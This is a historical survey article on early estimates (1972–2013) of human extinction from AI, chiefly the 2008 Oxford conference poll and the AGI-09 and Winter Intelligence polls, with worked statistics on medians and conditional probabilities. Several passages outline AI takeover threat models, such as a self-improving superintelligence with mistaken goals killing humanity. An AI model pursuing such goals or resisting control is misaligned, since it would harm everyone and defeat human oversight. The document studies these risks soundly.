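# Early survey estimates of human extinction from AI, 2008 to 2013

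## Background: putting a probability on human extinction before 2008

Between 2008 and 2013, researchers ran a handful of small surveys on the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the best known, conducted at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, the median estimate for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 was 5%. These surveys were the first to collect numerical estimates of the risk. A 1972 poll of computer scientists had recorded answers in words, and the few earlier numerical estimates covered the end of humanity or of civilisation from all causes, each the judgement of a single writer or team.

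### Probability without a frequency

An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. Human extinction has not happened and could happen only once, so its probability cannot be calculated this way. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Existential Risks* that impacts by small meteors help to quantify the chance of one large enough to destroy the species, but that most of the serious dangers have no precedent. AI has none either. In 2008 nobody had built a machine of general human ability, so there was no record of how often such machines cause harm.

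Bostrom (2012) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that humanity's survival through hundreds of thousands of years of eruptions and asteroids is a good reason to expect it to survive natural hazards for another hundred years. He sees no reason in that record for confidence about new technologies, which he describes as threats "we have no track record of surviving".

Any figure for extinction by AI is therefore a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that it will happen. Someone who gives 5% claims to be about as confident of the event as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty. For ordinary events, people can be held to such numbers through bets, or an observer can check over many forecasts whether about one in twenty of the events rated at 5% happens. Neither method works for human extinction. Bostrom remarks that "only a fool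 would bet on human extinction", because nobody could collect the winnings, and an observer would have only one event to check, with nobody left to record it if it happened. An observer can still examine a person's reasons and check that the estimates are consistent, since extinction by AI cannot be likelier than extinction from all causes.

A subjective probability can still guide a decision. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time, given what people knew then. He later illustrated the point with an empty cave, which is unsafe for you to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it. Bostrom's probability, however, is the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence, whereas a survey records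 only what its respondents believed when they answered.

### The outcomes and the arithmetic

Human extinction means the death of every human being; a plague that spared a few thousand islanders would not qualify. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide collapse from which the survivors never recover. Because existential catastrophe includes extinction, a consistent person must give it at least as high a probability over the same period. However, Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so on a literal reading, a world in which machines replaced every human and then flourished might count as extinction but not as an existential catastrophe.

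In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) define superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain.

A conditional estimate is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. Müller and Bostrom asked for one by telling respondents to assume that a machine able to do most human jobs "will at some point exist" and then judge its effect on humanity. Multiplying a conditional estimate by the probability of the condition gives an overall estimate. A person who gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and a 10% chance of causing extinction within the century if it does, gives extinction by that route a 4% chance. Quoting the 10% as the overall estimate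 would overstate it by a factor of two and a half.

The last distinction is between the median and the mean of a group's answers. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer when ranked by size, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 19.6%, and almost all of the difference comes from the person who answered 80%.

### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, reported an early poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973). He wanted an objective way to forecast the field's progress and social effects but admitted that none existed, so he offered samples of opinion instead. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Most of them thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Of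 those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half regarded the risk as "negligible", most of the rest as "substantial", and a few as "overwhelming".

The answers show that the worry was respectable among specialists 36 years before the Oxford conference, but they can't be converted into a probability. One respondent's "substantial" may have meant 5% and another's 50%, and Michie does not say how many of the 67 answered. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a project that collects forecasts about AI, notes that the article gives few other details about method and leaves it unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The answers on when computers would reach adult human intelligence are better reported, but the figures are still doubtful. Müller and Bostrom print them as percentages (1% for ten years, 17% for twenty,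 19% for fifty, 25% for longer), but these add up to 62, which would fit better as a number of people out of 67. Either way, hardly anyone expected such a machine within ten years.

A takeover is also different from extinction. In June 1972 Michie had taken part in a meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history, describes how ten men from the field and related industries met there to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence, then put off any action to an uncertain future. The danger Michie reports from the meeting is that city dwellers would come to depend on computer networks for electricity, policing, banking and other services, and that nobody would fully understand or control those networks any longer. The remedies discussed included procedures for auditing programs. If the poll's respondents pictured something similar,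 the risk they called "substantial" was a loss of control that people would survive.

### Individual figures, 1996 to 2006

Estimates of the probability of human extinction came later, from people writing about all the dangers together. In *The end is nigh*, the Canadian philosopher John Leslie (1996) reviewed nuclear war, biological weapons, damage to the ozone layer and other hazards, and gave a "guesstimate" of about 5% for extinction within five centuries. He then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised. The argument starts from the fact that roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, a person living today has an ordinary place in the sequence of births, but if it lasts for many more centuries or settles the galaxy, that person belongs to a tiny early minority, perhaps one in 10,000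 or fewer than one in ten million. A hypothesis becomes more probable when it makes what we observe unsurprising, so Leslie concluded that early extinction is more likely than the hazards alone suggest.

Leslie did not get the 40% by applying his own ratio of one in ten against one in 10,000. That ratio would multiply the odds by 1,000 and take a starting figure of 5% to about 98%, whereas going from 5% to 40% multiplies them by about 13. He evidently gave the argument some credit, but far less than full credit. His book *The End of the World*, published a month after the article, gives another figure. In *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, the engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as "inclined to say" that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was perhaps as high as 70%, which leaves a risk of 30%. Bracewell complained that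 Leslie had assessed danger after danger, declined to combine the probabilities by standard actuarial methods, and simply told readers how he felt.

Leslie includes computers among his dangers. They control nuclear weapons and run information systems that might break down, and he reports that some AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced humans altogether. He gives no separate probability for any of these dangers. In Bracewell's list of the risks in the book, "disasters connected with computers" is one of 23 entries, not counting the philosophical ones.

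Nick Bostrom's figure comes from the 2002 paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. He restates it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), writing that it would be misguided to assign less than 25% to an existential disaster this century. The 25% is a minimum, not a best guess, and it covers more than extinction. The time frame is not firm, because Bostrom repeats the figure without a time limit in another essay, on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He adds there that attempts to quantify such risks involve "a large helping of subjective judgment". The 2002 paper comes closer than the other early sources to singling out AI. In it, Bostrom lists possible sudden ends of intelligent life roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of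 a computer simulation in which we might be living, and ahead of engineered disease. Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not assign probabilities to the entries.

The most pessimistic figure, and the easiest to misquote, comes from Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. He wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were no better than 50–50 that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century (quoted in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a sceptical review by Tickell, 2003). This is not an estimate of extinction, since a civilisation can fall and leave hundreds of millions of people alive. The publisher's subtitle nevertheless referred to a 50–50 threat to humanity's survival, and Bostrom's summary of the book gives Rees's odds as those "that we shall survive the twenty-first century". In an article published before the book, Rees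 focused on engineered viruses and on lone attackers whose repeated outrages might make society corrode and regress, and he gave no figure for AI.

The last of the early numbers has a quite different origin. The *Stern Review* (2006), a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, needed a rate at which to discount the welfare of future generations. Its authors held that the only sound ethical reason for giving later people less weight is that they may never exist. They therefore treated the discount rate as a yearly risk that the human race comes to an end, and worked with 0.1%. If the risk stays constant at δ a year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−δt). For a century at 0.1% that gives:

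Probability of survival = e^(−0.001 × 100) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

Probability of extinction ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or 9.5%

A yearly extinction risk of 0.1% comes to 9.5% over a century, slightly less than 100 × 0.1% = 10%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. Bostrom cites the 9.5% in a footnote as the equivalent of the yearly rate, and it already appears in a table in the review's annex.

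Stern's team called the implied risk high and did not believe they had measured it. They observed that if it had held in the past, it would be remarkable that humans had survived so long. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. They had in mind extinction by a shock from outside the problem under study, for which they used the metaphor of a meteorite, and AI played no part in it.

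By the same formula, the 30% risk over five centuries in Leslie's book would be about 7% a century if it were constant. The two figures for extinction itself are therefore 7% and 9.5%. Their closeness is little evidence for either, since one comes from what a philosopher was inclined to believe and the other from a discounting assumption. The much higher figures, 25% and 50%, are for broader outcomes, so the four are not rival answers to one question. Bostrom adds that people who think the threats are severe are presumably more likely to write books about them, so the published figures may be too high.

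### The Future of Humanity Institute

One way around that difficulty is to survey people who have not written a book on the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute ran or co-ran three of the early surveys: the one at the Oxford conference of 2008, a poll at another conference in 2011, and the larger poll that Vincent Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013. The institute was a research centre in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its staff included Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord. Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024.

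Its staff thought AI could be lethal because, as Bostrom had written in 2002, the makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that would lead it to destroy humankind, and its intellectual advantage might give it the power to do so. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to find the answer, killing the person who asked.

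## Extinction by 2100: the 2008 Oxford survey

The institute ran its first survey at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The conference was about disasters that could kill a large part or all of humanity. Participants estimated the chances of eight kinds of disaster, including mass killing by superintelligent AI.

### The conference

Hughes (2008) reports in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković organised the meeting to bring together some of the contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays the two had just edited. The Future of Humanity Institute (2008) scheduled 21 lectures, including an opening address by Sir Crispin Tickell, who directed a policy foresight programme at the university. Astronomers lectured on asteroids, comets and exploding stars, and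 John Oxford on the 1918 influenza. Joseph Cirincione covered nuclear war, and William Potter and Gary Ackerman covered nuclear terrorism. Other speakers dealt with biotechnology, insurance, climate change, social collapse and the fear that particle physics experiments might go wrong. James Hughes and Steve Rayner spoke about why people believe in coming catastrophes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the only lecture about AI on the last morning of the event. The Oxford Martin School's web page about the event, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), lists nanotechnology and the long-term fate of the universe among the topics, but not AI.

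Ronald Bailey covered the conference for the American magazine *Reason*, and the institute paid his travel costs. His closing dispatch, *The End of Humanity*, outlines Yudkowsky's argument. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could also rewrite its own program, with each improvement helping it make the next, and would soon be far more capable than its makers. Most possible minds are nothing like human ones, and nobody knew how to pick out a friendly one. Yudkowsky added that people could not learn from a first failure, because an unfriendly machine would kill everyone.

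Besides invited experts, anyone could apply to attend for a fee, and the registration page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* (2008) offers students a reduced rate of £40. Attendance figures are hard to find, but in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bailey describes the audience on the first evening as "small, and rather dapper".

### The questions and the medians

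Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published the results in a five-page report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), which the institute counts as its first research report. They describe an informal survey in which participants gave their "best guess" at the chance of each type of disaster before 2100, at three levels of harm: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. The table gives the median answers. The last column shows the extinction figure divided by the figure for at least a billion dead.

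| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI (total) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total) | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars (total) | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
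| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% | n/a |

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building products atom by atom. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who lectured on it, expected it to lead to desktop factories that could make almost anything, including weapons far more powerful than existing ones.

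The rows count deaths in two ways. For wars, nuclear terrorism and AI, respondents estimated the total killed over the whole period, so many small wars could together kill more than a million people. For pandemics and nanotech accidents, they considered only the single worst event. The first column is therefore a poor guide to which danger respondents thought more likely to kill a million, but the difference matters little for extinction, which can happen only once.

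Sandberg and Bostrom introduce all the survey's questions as being about disasters before 2100, although only the row for total extinction repeats the date. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, notes that an academic review describes the figures for particular risks as having no time limit. He thinks the review is mistaken, and the survey report supports him.

The two highest medians for extinction, 5% each, were for technologies that did not exist in 2008. In an article about the conference that August, summarised on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, Michael Brooks concluded that the risks from nanotechnology and AI were among those that remained unquantifiable. The survey had just given figures for both, but these recorded opinion, and Brooks may have meant a stricter kind of quantification.

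The ranking agrees fairly well with other accounts of the meeting. Bailey reports that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism did not think either could cause extinction, whereas AI and nanotechnology were considered capable of it. Four days after the conference, Sandberg listed the top concerns about human survival in *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008) as biological weapons, nanotech weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", by which he meant extinction events that nobody had yet thought of. However, Bailey reports that the biggest risks Bostrom named when he opened the conference included nuclear war, engineered plagues and a nanotechnology arms race, and does not mention AI among them.

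The AI figure is an overall estimate, not one conditional on superintelligence arriving, so people with very different views can give the same answer. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, should answer 5%. Someone who puts those chances at 10% and 50% should also answer 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report any estimate of when superintelligence would arrive, so readers cannot split the 5% into the chance that it arrives and the chance that it then kills everyone.

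The question is also limited to killings "by superintelligent AI", which excludes deaths from less capable AI, such as those caused by a fault in an automated weapons system. A machine that took permanent control but left people alive would not count either, though this could be an existential catastrophe. It is unclear whether respondents counted killings by a superintelligence acting on a human owner's orders.

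### A billion dead, or everyone

The median estimate was 5% both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing human extinction. Since extinction would also kill at least a billion people, the equal figures imply that an AI disaster that killed a billion would almost certainly kill everyone. By contrast, the medians for natural pandemics were 60% for a million deaths, 5% for a billion and 0.05% for extinction, which implies that only about one in a hundred pandemics that killed a billion people would cause extinction.

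Yudkowsky's lecture suggests a reason for the difference. He said there would be no final battle with an unfriendly AI and nowhere to hide, because it could find people wherever they were. A virus, by contrast, may never reach an isolated island, and some of the people it infects may recover. In his summary of the conference, Sandberg suggested that underground refuges could greatly improve the species' chances, and that a cheaper option was to keep remote nomadic peoples self-sufficient. Such measures might work against a disease but would do little against an intelligent opponent trying to kill everyone.

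The comparison can be made more exact with a power law, a pattern that Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson both discussed in connection with disasters. On a power law, multiplying the death toll by a given factor always divides the probability by the same amount. For natural pandemics, going from a million deaths to a billion, a thousandfold increase, cuts the median from 60% to 5%, or by a factor of 12. Going from a billion deaths to the whole world population of 2008, about 6.7 billion, is a much smaller step. The same law would cut the probability by a factor of only about two:

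12^(log 6.7 ÷ log 1,000) ≈ 12^0.275 ≈ 2

That would put extinction by a natural pandemic at about 2.5%. The median was 0.05%, fifty times lower, so respondents evidently believed that something would stop a pandemic from killing the last survivors. For AI, the median only halves, from 10% to 5%, when the death toll rises a thousandfold from a million to a billion, and the power law would then put extinction at about 4%. The median for extinction was 5%, but these were rough guesses, so the difference means little. The AI figures are unusual mainly because the probability falls so little between a million deaths and extinction, and less because the last two medians are equal.

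Even so, the 10% estimate for a million deaths is twice the 5% estimate for a billion. The typical respondent seems to have allowed for AI disasters that killed millions but not a billion. Yudkowsky's view was more severe. Bailey quotes him as saying, "Failure kills you immediately."

Equal medians do not show that most respondents considered the two outcomes equally likely. Suppose three people gave 2%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths and, in the same order, 0.1%, 5% and 10% for extinction. Both medians would be 5%, but only the second person would think that a disaster on that scale was certain to kill everyone. The first would think extinction twenty times less likely than a billion deaths. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so someone who thought extinction slightly less likely might still have answered 5% to both questions.

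The smallest figures in the table raise a different problem, which Sandberg himself addressed at the conference in a lecture with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Toby Ord. As the Future of Humanity Institute's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) summarise it, an expert who calculates a very low probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. Suppose someone's reasoning about natural pandemics leads to 0.05%, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and in that case the true risk is 10%. The overall probability is then:

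0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.15%

Allowing for a 1% chance of error has tripled the estimate. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 5%, so small doubts of this kind affect the medians for AI and nanotech weapons less than those for natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism.

### Adding up the risks

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%, slightly below the 19% that respondents gave for extinction from any cause. Simple addition overstates the combined risk, because it counts twice any future in which two of the dangers would each have been enough to kill everyone. If the eight are independent, meaning that one happening makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of escaping all of them comes from multiplying the chances of escaping each:

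Survival = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

Extinction ≈ 1 − 0.836 = 0.164, or 16.4%

The combined figure still includes nuclear war twice, because "all wars" already covers it. Without the separate 1% for nuclear war, the figure falls to 15.6%.

The categories may overlap further, since an army could use nanotech weapons or an engineered disease, and the deaths would then also count under war. But the median for nanotech weapons, 5%, is higher than the 4% for all wars. That could not happen if everyone had answered both questions consistently and counted every nanotech attack as an act of war. Some respondents may have been thinking of attacks by individuals, since Treder and Phoenix had warned that one person with a desktop factory could do great damage. Others may have answered only one of the questions or not compared their answers.

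Between 15.6% and 19% there is a gap of 3.4 percentage points. If dangers missing from the list accounted for all of it, and were independent of the others, they would need a combined probability of about 4%:

1 − (0.81 ÷ 0.844) ≈ 0.04

That would make unlisted dangers about as serious as all wars combined. Sandberg's argument for taking them seriously starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. If disasters explain that absence, he reasoned, they must be very large and hard to predict even for a civilisation that suspects they exist. He therefore included unforeseen extinction events among the main concerns. Several respondents evidently thought along similar lines, because they added "other risks" to the list, including unknowable ones.

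The gap may also mean nothing at all, because medians of separate questions need not add up to the median total, even when every individual's answers do. Take three people who each put the total risk of extinction at 10%. The first blames AI for all of it, the second nanotechnology and the third war. Two of the three give 0% for each danger, so all three medians are 0%, while the median total is 10%. Now suppose that the first person divides the 10% equally between AI and nanotechnology, the second between AI and war, and the third between nanotechnology and war. Each danger now has a median of 5%, and the medians add up to 15%, but everyone still puts the total at 10%. (The example ignores the small correction for futures with two fatal disasters.)

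In a related warning, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) note in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that combining a group's median for the arrival of superintelligence with its median for extinction given that arrival can produce a result substantially different from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence. For the same reason, the medians of 5% and 19% don't show that respondents attributed about a quarter of the total risk to AI. Some may have attributed nearly all of it to AI and others none.

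The 19% is a strange number for a best guess, as most people would write 15% or 20%. Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain it, but it could be the midpoint between two middle answers, such as 18% and 20%, or the answer of someone who added up smaller figures.

Aird converts the 19% into a yearly risk of about 0.23%, or roughly 20.5% over a full century. The yearly figure is more than twice the 0.1% that Stern's team had assumed for discounting. The conversion spreads the risk evenly over the 92 years, but people at the conference did not see the risk as even. Sandberg wrote in his summary that the main risks were low at the time but likely to grow, and Bostrom told the audience that the biggest were probably decades away. A respondent who agreed with them would have put most of the 19% in the later part of the century.

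### What the report leaves out

*Global catastrophic risks survey* (2008) does not include the number of people who answered, and neither does the institute's web page about it or Oxford University's archive entry. The number of people who received a form is also missing, so nobody can calculate a response rate. If the 5% for AI is the median of ten answers rather than a hundred, two or three more people with a different opinion could have moved it noticeably.

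Sandberg and Bostrom also do not give the respondents' fields. The lectures suggest a mixed group with few AI specialists, but the speakers may not be typical of the respondents. An astronomer's 5% for AI would be based on different knowledge than a computer scientist's 5%. The same problem affects the estimates for the other risks, since an AI researcher may have known little about pandemics.

The questionnaire is also missing. The report has the row headings and a one-sentence description of the task, but it does not define superintelligence or give the order of the questions. The order could have affected the answers, because respondents might have added up their estimates for the eight separate dangers to reach a total, or started with a total and divided it among them. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the survey took place during the conference, which lasted from Thursday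 evening to Sunday afternoon. Yudkowsky's lecture on AI, which made the conference's main case for the danger, did not begin until 10.25 on the Sunday, so some respondents may have handed in the form before hearing it and others soon after.

The report also doesn't give the respondents' reasons. The 5% for AI could reflect Yudkowsky's argument, some other route to disaster, or a feeling that the possibility deserved a small but not negligible number. The explanation above for the equal second and third figures is therefore an inference from the lectures.

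An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, shifted slightly to keep them all visible, with a bar for the median. The text gives no mean, range or quartiles for any question, so the dots are the only record of how much respondents disagreed about AI. A median of 5% could mean that everyone answered between 3% and 7%, or that nearly half thought extinction by AI impossible, nearly half thought it more likely than not, and a few answered 5%.

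Sandberg and Bostrom left blank answers out of their calculations, mentioned several biases that might have distorted the results, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". In his blog post four days after the conference, Sandberg was more critical of such exercises in general, though he did not mention that he had just helped to run one. He wrote that merely having people estimate likelihoods was "to invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

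### Further risks and advice to governments

Respondents could also write in dangers not on the list. Several named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, or ecological and resource crises. Others suggested asteroids and comets, genocide, electromagnetic pulses, physics research, contamination carried back by space probes, a decline in quality assurance, and a high-tech attack on societies that depend on fragile computer systems. Sandberg and Bostrom report no probabilities for these additions, and some of them, such as genocide or a totalitarian government, could be terrible without threatening extinction.

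The last question was about recommendations for policymakers. Several respondents argued for nuclear disarmament, or at least for reducing arsenals below the size that could cause an existential catastrophe. On biotechnology, they discussed global regulation and a scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel, and showed much interest in better defences against misuse.

There was no such agreement about AI, which the report groups with nanotechnology and the enhancement of human thinking. Some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would develop them first, understand the risks and use them against other catastrophes. The second group's advice makes sense only if the technology is coming anyway or if its benefits outweigh the danger of hurrying. Yudkowsky had argued that AI was essentially inevitable,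 because nobody could control the spread of computers, and that a friendly AI would reduce many other risks. But he did not call for a crash programme. He told the conference that neither money nor regulation would be an easy solution, and he recommended mathematical research on making AI friendly.

The day after the conference, many of the participants met British policymakers at a workshop on the same risks. The organisers' *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists six main recommendations to the government. One was to assess catastrophic risks with more careful methods, including prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing one another's answers. Others dealt with nuclear material, biological weapons and climate legislation, but none of the six mentioned AI.

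## How harmful human-level AI would be if built: the conference polls of 2009 and 2011

In the 2008 survey, someone who thought superintelligent AI would be very dangerous but was unlikely to arrive before 2100 had good reason to give a low figure. Three conference polls over the next three years separated the danger from the likelihood of arrival. The organisers asked people to suppose that human-level AI had been built, or took its arrival for granted, and asked how it would turn out for humanity. Unlike the 5% figure from 2008, the results are conditional on human-level AI being built, and none of them is for extinction alone.

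### AGI-09: three possible developers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is another name for AI with the broad abilities of a person, and people trying to build it hold their own conferences. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 participants at one of these conferences, AGI-09, held in Washington DC in March 2009. A magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), had already described the highlights. Eleven of the 21 worked or studied at universities, including six PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively engaged in AI research, so they were a far more specialised group than the audience in Oxford the year before.

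Baum and his co-authors used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from a small number of specialists. They adapted their questions from several earlier exercises, mainly one from 2006 on aerosol forcing, the effect of airborne particles on the Earth's energy balance. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, everyone answered a standard set of questions and then individual follow-up questions. Respondents gave a best estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident it would have arrived. For harm, they gave one probability for each of three cases.

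Respondents gave separate estimates of the probability of a "strongly negative-to-humanity outcome" if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the United States military or a private company seeking profit. A computer passes the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human. Extinction would qualify as such an outcome, but so might a permanent dictatorship or a war that killed hundreds of millions.

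The answers "diverged wildly", as Goertzel and colleagues put it. Four of the 21 gave a negative outcome more than 60% whoever the developer was. Those four were enough to put the group's mean above 11% in all three cases, even if the other 17 had all answered zero:

4 × 60% ÷ 21 ≈ 11.4%

In that extreme case, the median would have been zero. The real median could have been much higher, because the other 17 could have answered anything up to 60%, and more than that for one or two of the developers. The journal paper charts each person's answer separately in each case and concludes that the experts lacked consensus.

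Only four people gave the same probability for all three developers. They were not necessarily the four pessimists, since someone who answered 70%, 80% and 90% would also be above 60% throughout. The other 17 gave probabilities that depended on who built the AI first. Several respondents worried more about the AI itself, and others about misuse by the people who controlled it. Either worry could make the developer important, because the risk of misuse may depend on whether the AI belongs to an army or can be downloaded by anyone, and the risk from the AI itself may depend on how careful its makers are likely to be.

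A respondent's three answers can't be added together, because only one developer can be first. To get a single figure, each answer has to be weighted by the chance of that developer winning. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% for an open-source project, 60% for the military and 30% for a company, and thinks their chances of being first are 20%, 30% and 50%:

0.2 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 37%

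None of the questions AI Impacts lists is about those chances. The three cases also leave out universities and all governments except the US government.

The Turing test was an awkward milestone for a question about danger because respondents disagreed about how capable a machine would have to be to pass it. Some participants asked which version the organisers meant, and the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation, since a simple chatbot might get through five minutes. One respondent thought the test harder than Nobel-quality science because a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities", so he was considering an AI that was already cleverer than people in some respects when it passed. Someone who thought of the test as ordinary social conversation may have been judging a much weaker machine, with superhuman AI still years away. Part of the spread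 in the answers could therefore come from people imagining different machines.

Respondents did not have to estimate the chance of a good outcome, but their comments suggested to Goertzel and colleagues that hope for one was a core motive for research in the field. One expert looked forward to great wealth, great health and early retirement for everyone. Another predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all the decently paid jobs that then existed. The article calls this disruptive but not necessarily bad. If the chance of a strongly negative outcome is 30%, the remaining 70% covers all other outcomes, including mixed ones like this.

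### Winter Intelligence: five possible outcomes

The Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 poll covered good outcomes as well as bad. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports the results from 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Participants in the institute's Winter Intelligence Conference in Oxford filled them in on 16 January, a day of lectures on the future of machine intelligence. The institute's programme for that day lists Bostrom on controlling a superintelligence, Demis Hassabis on building AGI using neuroscience, and finally Yudkowsky on why friendly AI is "not that simple".

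The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a much harder test than an hour's conversation. Respondents then divided their probability among five outcomes for the "ultimate consequences" of creating such a machine, and of machines beyond human level. The outcomes were "extremely good", good overall, neutral overall, bad overall, and "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Müller and Bostrom later used much the same five outcomes in their larger poll.

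The last label is ambiguous. A disaster that killed two billion people would be extremely bad, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered. Some respondents may have put such disasters in the fifth box and others in the fourth. The question also had no deadline, so a respondent could include a catastrophe centuries away.

Sandberg and Bostrom show the results for this question only in a chart, without numbers. One figure in circulation, a 33% chance of an extremely bad outcome, comes from a reader's comment under *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, an online post announcing the report. The reader attributes the figure to the survey but does not say whether it is a mean or a median, or how he got it, so it is weak evidence. For comparison, someone with no opinion who spread the probability evenly over the five boxes would put 20%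 in each.

Taken together, the answers were bimodal, with peaks at "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Sandberg and Bostrom say that this was "not due to polarization between two views". Many individuals gave strong weight to both extremes. Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011), repeated the point on his blog in *When will we get our robot overlords?*, but neither account includes the number of people who answered this way.

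The average alone could not have shown the difference. In the made-up example below, one group is half optimists and half pessimists, and everyone in the other group is unsure.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each optimist | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Each pessimist | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Average of the divided group | 35% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |
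| Each member of the unsure group | 35% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35% |

The two groups have the same averages but call for different responses. In the divided group, half the people think an extremely bad outcome is impossible and would see no need for precautions against it, so a policymaker would have to find out which side had the better arguments. In the unsure group, everyone thinks there is about a one in three chance of disaster, so there is no such dispute to settle. The divided group's median is also sensitive to small changes in membership. Its median for "extremely bad" would be 0% with six optimists and five pessimists, and 70% with the numbers reversed. Adding another unsure person to the unsure group would not change its median.

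Respondents may have thought the best and worst outcomes both likely, and the ones in between unlikely, because they expected the machine to be very powerful. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases or kill everyone, depending on its goals, it is hard to see how its arrival could make little difference. One correlation in the report fits this explanation. People who gave a later date for a 10% chance of human-level AI tended to give more probability to a neutral outcome (a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match). Perhaps they had in mind a less dramatic technology, or one that society would have more time to adjust to.

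One participant suggested that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits accompanied by an extraordinary need for control. The form had no place for that answer because it asked respondents to divide 100% among five boxes, which makes sense only if exactly one of them can be right.

Sandberg and Bostrom note "great disagreement and uncertainty" about whether the consequences would be catastrophic, and they compare this lack of consensus with the results from AGI-09. Answers evidently varied a good deal from person to person, though many people were also torn individually.

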